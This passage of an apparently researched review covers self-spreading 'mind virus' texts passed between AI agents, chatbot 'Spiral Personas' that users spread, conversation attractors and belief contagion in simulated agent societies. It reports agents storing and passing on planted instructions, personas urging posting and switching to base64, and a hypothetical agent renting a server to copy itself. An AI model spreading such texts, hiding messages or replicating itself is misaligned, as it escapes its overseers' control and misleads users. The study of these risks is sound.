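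Meetings produced a new carrier 55% of the time when the existing carrier had stored the text in its start-up file, compared with 17% when the text was only in other files. Most of the gap came from carriers that made no real attempt to pass the text on, which happened in 23% of meetings when it was in the start-up file and 68% when it was only in other files. When carriers did try, the success rates were much closer, at about 71% for the start-up file and 55% for other files.

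The agents chose where to store the text, and 88% of carriers put it in the start-up file. Because the location wasn't randomised, those that stored it elsewhere may have been less convinced to begin with. Still, an agent is unlikely to follow an instruction it hasn't read, and one that has just lost its memory has no particular reason to open an unfamiliar file.

### When spread becomes growth

If each carrier meets k new agents and each meeting succeeds with probability p, it produces k × p new carriers on average. The number of new carriers grows from one hop to the next if

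k × p > 1, or equivalently k > 1/p

The threshold is about 1.8 contacts per carrier at 55% (1/0.55) and about 5.9 at 17% (1/0.17). If every carrier meets three new agents, each produces 1.65 new carriers on average at 55%, so a single carrier leads to about 150 new ones at the tenth hop. At 17%, each produces only 0.51, and the text almost certainly dies out before then.

Real carriers would be a mixture. With 88% storing the text in the start-up file and 12% elsewhere, the average probability is about 50%, and the threshold is about two contacts.

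This calculation assumes that every contact is with an agent that doesn't yet have the text. In a company with 20 agents, carriers would soon be contacting one another. The calculation also assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. If only a quarter of an agent's contacts ran on a susceptible model and the rest were immune, the 55% would fall to about 14% and the threshold would rise to about 7.3 contacts.

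### Which agents resisted

Models in the chain varied greatly in how susceptible they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action seeds. Even when the researchers put a seed directly into its start-up file, the model refused to follow the seed, deleted it and warned the other agent. Attempts to breed a seed for Sonnet failed even when the action was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its start-up file was blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although neither had adopted AI supremacy in the coding team. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability doesn't reliably predict its resistance.

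Idle agents were more likely to become carriers. A blank start-up file made agents more susceptible, while a queue of coding tasks protected them, mostly by distracting them. A carrier would find files from its project, start working on them and not mention the text. A distinctive personality gave little protection against the action seeds. One agent told to act like a pirate accepted a seed and confirmed in pirate slang that it had carried it out. Agents were much more suspicious when their prompt described the other agent as a contact on a social network.

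The standard chain was therefore close to ideal for spread, because it gave two agents little to do except talk to each other. The researchers acknowledge this and add that agents in real systems may have shorter conversations and may be unable to edit their own standing instructions.

The strongest protection was a short warning in the start-up file that some ideas try to spread themselves, with an instruction to refuse any message that asked agents to do something and pass the message on. This stopped the action seeds completely. The researchers then tried to breed seeds that could get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested more than 150 seeds over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded a carrier to delete the text from its own file.

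The warning probably worked so well because the successful seeds all explicitly told the reader to pass them on, which made them easy to recognise. Seeds without a clear instruction tended to die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues can't rule out a subtler text that spreads without being so easy to recognise. Their breeding method was unlikely to find one, because the model writing the variations mostly produced explicit requests.

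### Copying that outlives the belief

In the belief experiments, the researchers tested separately whether a new agent's files would lead it to pass something on and whether the agent still expressed the original belief. Most retelling studies combine these two questions. To test for the belief, the researchers asked questions that didn't mention the seed. In a question about AI welfare, for example, a user asked for tips on shutting down some outdated agents. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2.

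Some seeds continued to spread through ten hops while the beliefs they carried faded. A seed about AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the idea of a chain of minds that treat one another as real. A seed about American dominance first told agents that they depended on American technology. Several hops later, agents were passing on a document about their dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The new version spread as well as the old one, but few people would call it political.

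Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Agents usually kept their existing start-up file, which told them to be helpful and careful, and merged the seed with it. They also retold the message in their own words, which made it more acceptable to them. This resembles the drift in ordinary retelling chains, except that the retold messages still included a request to continue the chain.

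The design makes this outcome more likely because an agent could go on to the next hop only if its files seemed likely to make it pass something on, whether or not it held the belief. A version could therefore stay in after losing the belief, but not after losing the request. This filter explains why every surviving version contained some kind of request. It doesn't explain why the success rate stayed steady, since the weaker versions could also have been less persuasive.

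A planted belief sometimes survives copying as well as the request to pass it on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents reproduced the belief in 69% of the new documents they wrote and the request in 68%, though they kept the request's exact wording in only 55%.

To preserve the beliefs, Papadopoulos and colleagues bred new seeds in the chain and scored them on both spread and belief. Many of the successful seeds included a request to copy at least part of the text exactly. The researchers compare them to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole start-up file with the text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often and kept the text in separate files. Several beliefs survived ten hops mostly intact, but many seeds that had done well over two hops still failed to preserve their belief in longer chains. None of the harmful beliefs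 spread on Claude Haiku 4.5.

A seed that asks to be copied exactly contains the kind of instruction that researchers chose in the retelling experiments. It can therefore stay the same even when it passes through a model that would normally reword it, as long as the model follows the instruction.

Copying was never perfect, and the researchers tested whether the occasional changes helped the action seeds spread. They ran each seed for 20 hops and allowed it to persist only in the start-up file. Two seeds stayed mostly unchanged because altered versions soon died out. The other two accumulated changes. The researchers then compared surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. Some spread better than the original, including versions that named earlier agents in the chain or used gentler language.

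Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret this as natural selection on a small scale. The result is the most direct evidence so far that differences between versions of a text can affect how many copies agents make. But a success rate near 50% measured over 50 meetings has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and when several versions are compared, one could easily look better by chance. The result would be much more convincing if a separate run produced the same advantages.

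### A feed full of other posts

To test a less favourable environment, the researchers built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Six agents filled it with ordinary posts and comments. A new agent then logged in and saw the seed as the latest post. If it stored the seed in its files, the researchers erased its context, advanced the site by two hours and let the agent log in again. If it then published a post promoting the seed, that post became the starting point for the next agent.

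The first agent took up some seeds, but no text-only seed reached a second agent. This was true with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, even when the requested action was harmless and the start-up files were blank. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages and had many other posts to read. When an agent that had taken up a seed wrote its own post, it tended to mix the seed with the philosophical topics already popular on the site. For example, one clear request to welcome newcomers became a long reflection on identity in which the practical instructions were hard to find.

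The researchers got the text to spread somewhat only when ordinary software did part of the copying. They altered an installation program so that it overwrote the files of any agent that ran it. Since the program copied the text automatically, an agent only had to run it and later write a persuasive post. Posts by agents with overwritten files passed the infection on about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 5% on GPT-5.4, and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers didn't test whether the newly infected agents would infect others.

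The simulated site had few members, and agents sometimes recognised names they had seen before, which may have made them less likely to post. Papadopoulos and colleagues still expect spread to be even harder on the real site, where their survey of posts found no convincing case of it. They describe mind viruses as a real but currently limited risk. The forum essay *frontier labs need an antimemetics division* cites the study as evidence that models' own ideas can spread whenever models talk to each other. It also calls such ideas "remarkably tame" so far, apart from one incident at OpenAI. The study only weakly supports the essay's broader claim, because the researchers had to breed the seeds and plant them.

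### The recurring persona

The bred seeds shared an odd style, whatever their subject. They referred to consciousness, memory and survival, used words such as "resonance" and "echo", and often sounded like science fiction or invented technical manuals. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the viral persona. IBTimes UK suggested in *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* that such themes may inherently spread more easily. Alternatively, Kimi K2.5, which wrote the variations, may tend to write this way when asked for a self-spreading idea.

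To separate these explanations, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write ten new seeds for each belief and action and didn't select among them. They repeated this with a prompt reworded to avoid language likely to suggest the themes, such as references to erased memory. Another model then checked which themes appeared in the new seeds and in the ones that had done well in breeding.

| Theme | New seeds, reworded prompt | New seeds, original prompt | Successful bred seeds |
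|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, signals, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

With the same prompt, most of the themes were about equally common before and after breeding, and convergence became much rarer. So the persona comes largely from the model that wrote the seeds, not from selection for themes that helped seeds spread. The prompt contributed too, since consciousness and persistence fell from 96% to 53% when the researchers reworded it. Four of the five other models they tried, including Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash, also used many of the themes, while Llama 3.3 mostly didn't.

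A theme can come from the writer's habits and still help a text spread. When the researchers had a model remove the themes from the seeds for the coding team, the seeds spread less, especially those carrying harmful beliefs. Spread also fell, usually by less, when they rewrote the seeds around two of the themes, so any rewrite seems to make a bred text spread somewhat less well. In the chain, most harmful beliefs spread less well without the themes, but the seed about American dominance spread better. The results for the action seeds were mixed, and some seeds bred from scratch without the themes also spread well.

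In a further experiment, the researchers measured how the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B differed between seeds with the themes and plain versions of those seeds. They then added this difference to the models' activity while the models role-played agents with an ordinary interest, such as a love of books. The models became considerably more likely to message another agent, although Gemma's output broke down when the researchers added too much. This suggests that the themes are linked to sharing inside the models. But the themed seeds may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the message, which the researchers acknowledge could alone explain the effect.

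Together, the experiments suggest that the themes slightly help some harmful seeds spread, perhaps by making the content seem more acceptable, but that seeds can also spread without them. Similar themes also appear without breeding, when models just talk to each other.

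## Recurring themes in model conversations and the personas users pass on

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom." Anthropic described the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The conversations repeatedly turned to the same theme, though the researchers hadn't given the models one.

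### Two copies of Claude with no task

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis and nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training.

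The researchers counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, while "dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54. The emoji averages are less informative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but it appeared in only 16.5% of them, and one conversation contained 2,725, about 90% of the total.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression from philosophy to symbols. Anthropic gave that figure only for discussions of consciousness, and said that "most" conversations reached the spiritual stage. The difference matters because consciousness is a fairly obvious subject for two chatbots that know they are talking to each other and have nothing to do, while the near-silence is harder to explain.

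The copies may have reached the bliss state partly because they had to keep replying. When the researchers let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before the spiritual stage. Two copies that have already said goodbye have little left to write except another goodbye, much as the small models in the monologue experiments kept offering help. But Claude also reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. In one test, it started by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with short Buddhist phrases.

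Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to an image generator repeatedly copying its own output until a small bias grows into a caricature. In a conversation, each copy of Claude would answer its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth. This account fits the general theory of attractors, but it doesn't explain why Claude leaned toward spirituality in the first place.

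### Where other models end up

Newer Claude models no longer reach the spiritual bliss state in Anthropic's tests. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Spiritual bliss was the end state in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly ended by exchanging single emojis. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies were still coherent at the end but kept returning to their inability to finish. The 32% isn't directly comparable with the earlier card's "most", because the later card describes bliss more narrowly, as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity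 symbols and celebratory emojis.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found the pattern in other companies' models too. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, assigned the conversations to six phases, from the opening to "symbolic compression", the last two of which counted as bliss. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these two phases within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

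The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's, which showed no bliss at all in that generation of models. The scoring might explain this. The judge had to choose one of six phases of progress toward bliss, so it might have put exchanges of bare emojis in the last phase, while Anthropic counted them separately. The opening prompts also differed. Three of the seven models mostly avoided the attractor under the same prompt, so it seems too strong to suggest, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues do, that it comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from a particular model.

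Conversations between other models can end up on less mystical topics. In *Models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 drifted into engineering. They produced version after version of a "Growth Contract", along with requests to each other for personal details that neither had. The starting text also affects where conversations end up. *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes a "sensual / embodied" cluster of end states in DeepSeek V3 and attributes it to the input conversations, about 20% of which were close to pornographic.

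Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, the debates started out alike but ended with content typical of that model. When two different models debated, they tended to move toward each other's typical content, though not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, and its messages alone were enough for them to pick up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Anthropic had noticed the same habit in Claude Haiku 4.5, which talked mainly about the exchange itself in half of its conversations with another copy.

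The themes that two models develop in a conversation normally stay in that conversation. Two new copies of Claude may also end up talking about bliss, but because of their training rather than anything the earlier pair wrote. The text itself reaches another conversation only if someone copies it there.

### How users carried a persona from chat to chat

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes large numbers of users passing on chatbot personas in 2025. Adele Lopez had read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had reportedly become psychotic. She found that psychosis was the exception. More often, a user's chatbot had taken on a named persona preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own awareness, and the user posted texts that brought out similar personas in other people's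 chats. Lopez calls these "Spiral Personas" and believes the bliss pattern is an instance of the same phenomenon. Their vocabulary overlaps with that of the bred seeds in the mind-virus experiments.

Lopez describes a typical case month by month, although she notes that the order and timing vary.

In April 2025, users reported that a chatbot had "awakened", nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun by pasting in a prompt that promised such an awakening. Lopez calls these prompts "seeds", though they were not part of an experiment. She tried a few on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half produced this kind of persona.

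In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a short preface followed by a long manifesto that the model wrote. The user gradually posts less about earlier interests, and the model starts to write most of the account's comments.

By June, the pair have a project. They may write and test new awakening prompts and spread them online. They may also assemble a file that describes the persona in enough detail for the user to restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Other pairs start a forum, campaign for AI rights or publish more manifestos, many of which are explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models.

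In July, some users post almost nothing of their own, and the personas of two users hold long conversations, with the users passing messages between them. Activity falls in August, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August. The company reversed the retirement within days, after users campaigned for the model's return.

A second user copies the persona by pasting a posted prompt into a chat. The model then writes in the persona's voice, and the second user posts a new prompt. This is a context loop in which a person passes the text along at every step, and it could become a training loop if developers train models on the posts.

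The loop probably has low fidelity. Lopez gave several models a message that one persona had written almost entirely in emojis and symbols. Most of them read it as a vague message about awareness and connection, Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. A style and a handful of themes seem to spread, with much looser copying of the wording.

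### What the collected cases leave open

Lopez gathered the cases by hand and avoided AI tools in case they sabotaged the work. In the comments, she said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and had seen many more. She guessed the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

Lopez cites 190 million daily users of ChatGPT, so 10,000 cases would be about one in 19,000. Even with an exact rate, her cases couldn't show that these personas encourage sharing more than other personas do, because she searched public posts and could only find cases where somebody had shared something. Nobody knows how many people pasted in an awakening prompt and got an ordinary answer, or how many personas appeared in private chats and never mentioned posting.

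The user also made a choice at every step, deciding to paste the prompt, keep talking, post the reply and post it again after moderators removed it. One commenter objected to the word "parasite" for this reason, arguing that users who believe the persona is sentient may be trying to help it out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that users' motives don't affect whether the persona behaves like a parasite, a term she reserves for personas that both spread and harm their users. Those motives still matter, because it is hard to predict which texts will spread without knowing why people share them.

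Users could also imitate one another. They read the same forums, and someone who has seen ten posts about spirals and flames may steer a chatbot toward those themes without pasting anything. Lopez argues that the main themes mostly arose independently, citing as part of the evidence that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. But people often forget where they picked up an idea. If the themes did arise independently, it was probably because GPT-4o tended to produce them for anyone who asked about its inner life. That would be biased transformation, which doesn't require one persona to descend from another.

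The timing gives some support to this last explanation. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few until March and a surge at the beginning of April. She suspects OpenAI's 27 March update to GPT-4o caused the surge. A sudden rise among people who mostly didn't know each other looks more like the result of a change in the model than of a text slowly passing from user to user. The fall in cases after GPT-4o's retirement also fits this explanation. The evidence is rough, since contagious growth can also look sudden and Lopez did not sample the posts systematically.

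### A persona with a goal, or a text that people share

Lopez offers several interpretations, and two of them make different claims about why the personas spread.

The first view is that the persona pursues its own spread. Users with very different interests ended up posting about the same subjects, which suggests to Lopez that the AI was driving the process. Many of the texts include a plan, such as reaching future training data. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance.

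The second account doesn't require any persona to have a goal. Chatbots produce many kinds of persona, and some happen to say things that make users post. Those are the ones other people see and copy. Lopez considers this the most likely explanation for most cases, but she still treats the personas as agents of some kind and told a commenter that she was increasingly convinced that words such as "trying" apply to them.

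The personas' stated plans are weak evidence that they have goals. Stories about AI are full of survival and secret messages, so a model playing an awakened AI would write about both whether or not anything in it aimed at them. Lopez also noticed that the few personas opposed to "Spiralism" seemed to mirror their users' opinions, so at least some of the content came from the users. But a persona can have a goal without being conscious or sincere. If it reliably finds new ways to get its text posted when the old ways fail, it has a goal in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour.

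The second reading can also go further than the evidence supports. Suppose 1,000 personas appear and ten of them urge their users to post. Anyone who searches Reddit will mostly find those ten, even if nobody copies their posts. This is a sampling effect, but it becomes selection if the ten posts also lead to more new personas of the same kind than other posts do.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same forum, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. A random sample of complete chats, which only the companies have, would help to answer that by showing how often a persona proposes posting and whether the user or the model brings it up first. Experiments could also test whether a persona has a goal or merely contains a request. If a user says that Reddit has banned the account, a persona with a goal should suggest another way to spread the text, while one that merely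 contains a request should repeat it or drop the subject. A persona with a goal should also have less reason to ask if the user says that the text is already everywhere.

To test for selection, researchers would need to know which posts led to which later personas. They could give randomly chosen users an awakening prompt either with or without its request to share, then count the later personas that came from each version. They could also measure how much of the persona appears without copying by having people who had never read the forums use GPT-4o from before and after the March update.

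### Agents that could copy their own files

The spread Lopez described depends on people. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum essay from March 2026, argues that agents could soon spread without them, but it doesn't report any observed case of this.

A large model's weights take up about a terabyte, according to the essay, which makes them hard to steal and run elsewhere. But only around 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of the program is free to download, and a company's servers run the model. In the essay's example, a woman asks her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its personality files over and starts the program, so that two agents with the same personality are running. The case becomes worrying if no person supervises the copy and it earns its own money,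 perhaps through scams, or finds free hosting.

The essay then predicts that the copies would evolve. Agents edit their own files, so the copies would come to differ, and those better at spreading would become more common. This would be selection in the strict sense. Ordinary software would do the copying, so it would be far more exact than in any chain of paraphrases. The copies would also have to pass the same growth threshold as the planted texts before their money ran out or somebody shut them down. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could all intervene, although the essay expects this to be difficult if an agent uses an open-weight model and hidden hosting.

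The files alone also don't determine behaviour. In the mind-virus experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted a self-spreading text from its start-up file, so the same 50 kilobytes could spread on one model and stop at once on another. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and describes it as much less serious than models that copy their own weights. It credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It proposes measuring whether an agent can keep a copy of itself running for a week and how often it would try.

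## Spreading a planted belief through a simulated society

Lopez could see which personas people had posted on Reddit, but not which posts had led to which later ones. Researchers who build a simulated society can log every message, and they know where a belief started because they planted it. It is still hard to decide when an agent believes something. An agent may recall a claim, say it agrees, or act differently because of it, and measuring these three things can give very different results.

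### Party invitations in a town of 25 agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents running on ChatGPT in a small video-game town. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, habits and neighbours, which the software stored as its first memories. Agents planned their own days and could talk to anyone nearby, so their plans determined who met whom.

An agent's full record of experiences was too long for a prompt. The software therefore scored every memory and included only the highest-scoring ones:

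score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scored each memory for recency, importance and relevance, rescaled each score to between 0 and 1, and added them. Recency fell by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent had last used the memory. The model rated importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance was how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation. News of an election with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 (1.6 in total) would therefore get into the prompt ahead of a fresher memory of tidying a room with 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1 (1.2). Dramatic news is more likely to be in an agent's prompt during a conversation, where it can spread, and each use makes the memory recent again.

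The researchers planted two pieces of news. One agent, Isabella, intended to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, was running for mayor. After two game days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. The number who knew of Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight, and the number who knew of the party from one to 13. The researchers checked the memory of every agent that claimed to know and found the conversation in which it had heard the news, so none had made it up.

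This check couldn't catch agents who had heard the news but failed to report it. In an interview, one agent who had heard about Sam's candidacy said he hadn't been following the election closely. Agents also added details. Isabella correctly named Sam as a candidate but claimed he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed.

Only five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others came to it. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. One guest invited another and came with him, and the researchers had written her crush on him into her profile. This was a single run, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between hearing about the party and attending is large.

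### Converts to the Spaghetti Monster

Neither piece of news required an agent to change its mind, but a religion might. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera tried to spread one among 500 agents in the video game Minecraft. They placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a joke religion about a Flying Spaghetti Monster, in one of six towns. The priests' profiles made them eager to convert others. The other agents had randomly generated personalities and could travel and talk freely.

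The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts were still rising after two hours, and the religion reached new areas as priests and converts travelled.

But an agent that said "I don't believe in the Spaghetti Monster" would have counted as a direct convert. The scoring also let agents move up from unconverted to indirect or direct convert but never back down, so the number of converts couldn't fall even if everyone lost interest. The experiment shows that the priests' vocabulary spread. It was run only once, with no comparison run without priests to show how often agents mention spaghetti anyway.

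A smaller experiment in the same project separates opinion from behaviour more clearly. Twenty-five agents lived under a law requiring them to put 20% of their belongings in a community chest, while three influencers argued for or against taxes. Feedback and votes moved toward the influencers' position, but the agents kept paying about 20%. In one run, a vote cut the rate to 5–10%, and payments then fell to 9%. When the researchers kept the law fixed regardless of the feedback, payments didn't change. Payments therefore followed the written law rather than the influencers' arguments.

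### Altered facts in a group chat

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, planted false facts in a model's weights instead of its prompt. They edited one agent so that it would say, for example, that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. They also trained it to give long answers full of supporting evidence. It then joined four unedited agents in a chat where every agent could see every message. The researchers told all five to discuss the topic but didn't tell any of them to persuade the others.

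The researchers tested 2,000 altered facts, 1,000 from each of two collections, on three small models. After three rounds of chat, the unedited agents gave the altered answer 22–51% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. For insulting or harmful versions, such as Lofton being a beggar, the range was 10–18%. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. But the edited agents themselves gave the harmful versions in only 15–37% of their final answers, compared with 44–80% for the ordinary ones, so the unedited agents may have adopted the harmful versions less often because they heard a weaker case for them.

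The unedited agents also influenced the edited one. On one collection, an edited agent running on Vicuna gave the altered answer 98.6% of the time when alone, but only 62.7% after the chat. The unedited Vicuna agents gave it 42% of the time when the question had its original wording and 27% when the researchers rephrased it. Some of them had apparently picked up an answer to a particular question without applying it more generally.

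### One letter against another

In a naming game, no answer is true or false, and the only aim is to match a partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents running on the same model play it in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if it matched the partner's letter and losing 50 if it didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds but no mention of a wider population. The researchers recorded only which letter each agent played, so they measured behaviour.

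Populations of all four models agreed on a single letter, and all but Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds. Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had no clear preference on their first move. For example, when choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on the first move and 56.3% on the third.

The bias came from how the agents responded to their history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Tests of single agents with empty memories would have found no preference, yet the population would have settled on M more often. Agents couldn't reword the letters, so M could become common only because agents chose it more often.

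The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other. Earlier experiments with people suggested that a minority of about 25% is enough to overturn a convention. In the simulations, the required share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the majority was using. The 2% figure, about one agent in 48, was for Llama 3 when the majority was using the weaker letter. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

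### What makes a belief spread further

Supporting evidence helped the altered facts spread, but more in some models than in others. In a test without chat, Vicuna gave the altered answer to 1.5% of questions from one collection. This rose to 48% when the prompt stated the altered answer, and to 87% when the prompt also included false evidence that Vicuna had written. Gemma already gave the altered answer 96% of the time after the bare statement, so evidence could raise the rate very little. Training the edited agent to be persuasive also helped most with Vicuna, where uptake in the chat rose from 23% to 42%. With the other two models, it rose by two to four percentage points on the same collection.

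*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a common explanation for several such effects. Whether an agent adopted a claim depended on the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability, and the agent's persona and earlier beliefs. These all seemed to act through one quantity, how well the claim fitted what the agent already accepted. By giving an agent a simple prior belief, researchers could make it accept social input readily, never, or to any degree in between.

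The same study found that an agent's probability of adopting a belief followed an S-shaped curve, which is typical of beliefs that need reinforcement. Suppose one neighbour persuades an agent 5% of the time, but three neighbours making the same claim persuade it 60% of the time. The belief would then spread most easily in a clustered network, where an agent's contacts also know one another and several of them are likely to hold it. The simulated beliefs did spread further in clustered networks. Removing them once they were established was also harder than preventing them would have been.

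News of a party is different, because one conversation is enough to pass it on. In a clustered network, many of those conversations would be with agents who already know. The network that spreads awareness fastest may therefore spread belief poorly, and vice versa.

More rounds of chat increased the uptake of altered facts, while larger groups reduced it. For Vicuna, uptake was 46% when the edited agent talked to one other agent and 29% when it talked to nine. The edited agent writes a smaller share of the messages in a larger group, which could explain the drop. Uptake was highest for all three models when the agents spoke in random order. With Vicuna and Gemma, it was higher when the edited agent spoke first than when it spoke last, but with LLaMA 3 it was lower.

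Agents can still be misled when they also hear the truth. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups had to work out a fact from their members' testimony. One key witness gave a false account, and a secondary witness gave the true one. By the third round, 58% of members had received both accounts, but fewer than 45% of these voted for the truth. The false account also spread faster. By the next round, it had reached 83% of the members who initially had only the true account, while the true account had reached 38% of those who initially had only the false one.

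The false account probably owed much of its advantage to the role of the witness who gave it. This was the more important witness, whose testimony agents had adopted about 61% of the time in the comparison condition, and deception raised the rate to 71%. The result therefore doesn't show that false claims are naturally more contagious. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a useful control for this problem. It measures how often agents in a three-way debate switch to a misinformed agent's answer and how often they switch to an ordinary peer's in the same debates. Only the difference between the two rates can reflect a special advantage for misinformation.

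Stored text can spread a belief after the conversation ends. Ju and colleagues saved the group chats in a searchable archive, then questioned agents that had no other access to the conversation. With ten retrieved passages in their prompts, these agents gave the altered answer 40–51% of the time on one collection and 26–32% on the other, roughly as often as agents in the live chat. Ju and colleagues call this a second hop, but some passages came from the edited agent itself, so the altered fact may have reached the questioned agents without any other agent repeating it.

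The agents in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) have private memories and publish articles on a shared, searchable web. An honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can write an article supporting it, which another agent may later find by searching. A reader who finds several such articles might take them for independent confirmation, even though the claim in all of them came from one source.

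Results also differed between models in nearly every experiment that compared them, as they did for the ideologies that researchers bred to spread in agent teams. But a model's willingness to accept claims can also depend heavily on its prompt. *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025) gave agents personas that were very likely to accept rumours, very unlikely to, or randomly varied. Rumours spread less as the personas became more resistant. This shows that the agents followed their personas, but it is only weak evidence of how easily a rumour would spread among agents without assigned personas.

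### When the prompt supplies the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* examines how common this problem is. Its name stands for six requirements for simulations that claim to show human-like social behaviour. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, and have lasting memories. Prompts should control the agents' behaviour as little as possible, agents should not know what the experiment is testing, and researchers should compare the results with data on real people.

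The researchers checked 576 simulations from 350 papers, and only 14 met all six requirements. They also gave the simulations' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was for. The models identified the purpose correctly in 65% of cases. An agent that recognises a famous experiment might reproduce the published result, whatever the other agents do.

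The same models judged that 51% of the prompts steered agents unnecessarily, but that figure is less certain because GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The recognition figure is limited in a different way, because a model that can guess an experiment's purpose when asked may not use this knowledge while playing an agent, and most of the original simulations ran on older models.

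The researchers therefore repeated five published experiments with different prompts or procedures.

| Original finding | Main change | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% believed it | 33% believed it |
| Friendships among three agents become balanced | Agents infer relationships from conversation | 61% balanced | 34% balanced |
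| Messages stay accurate along a chain | No instruction to be accurate | Slower loss of meaning | Faster loss of meaning |
| Agents follow the majority | Discussion replaces a count of others' answers | More switching | Less switching |
| A few agents collect many friends | Conversation replaces a count of friends | Very uneven numbers | Similarly uneven numbers |

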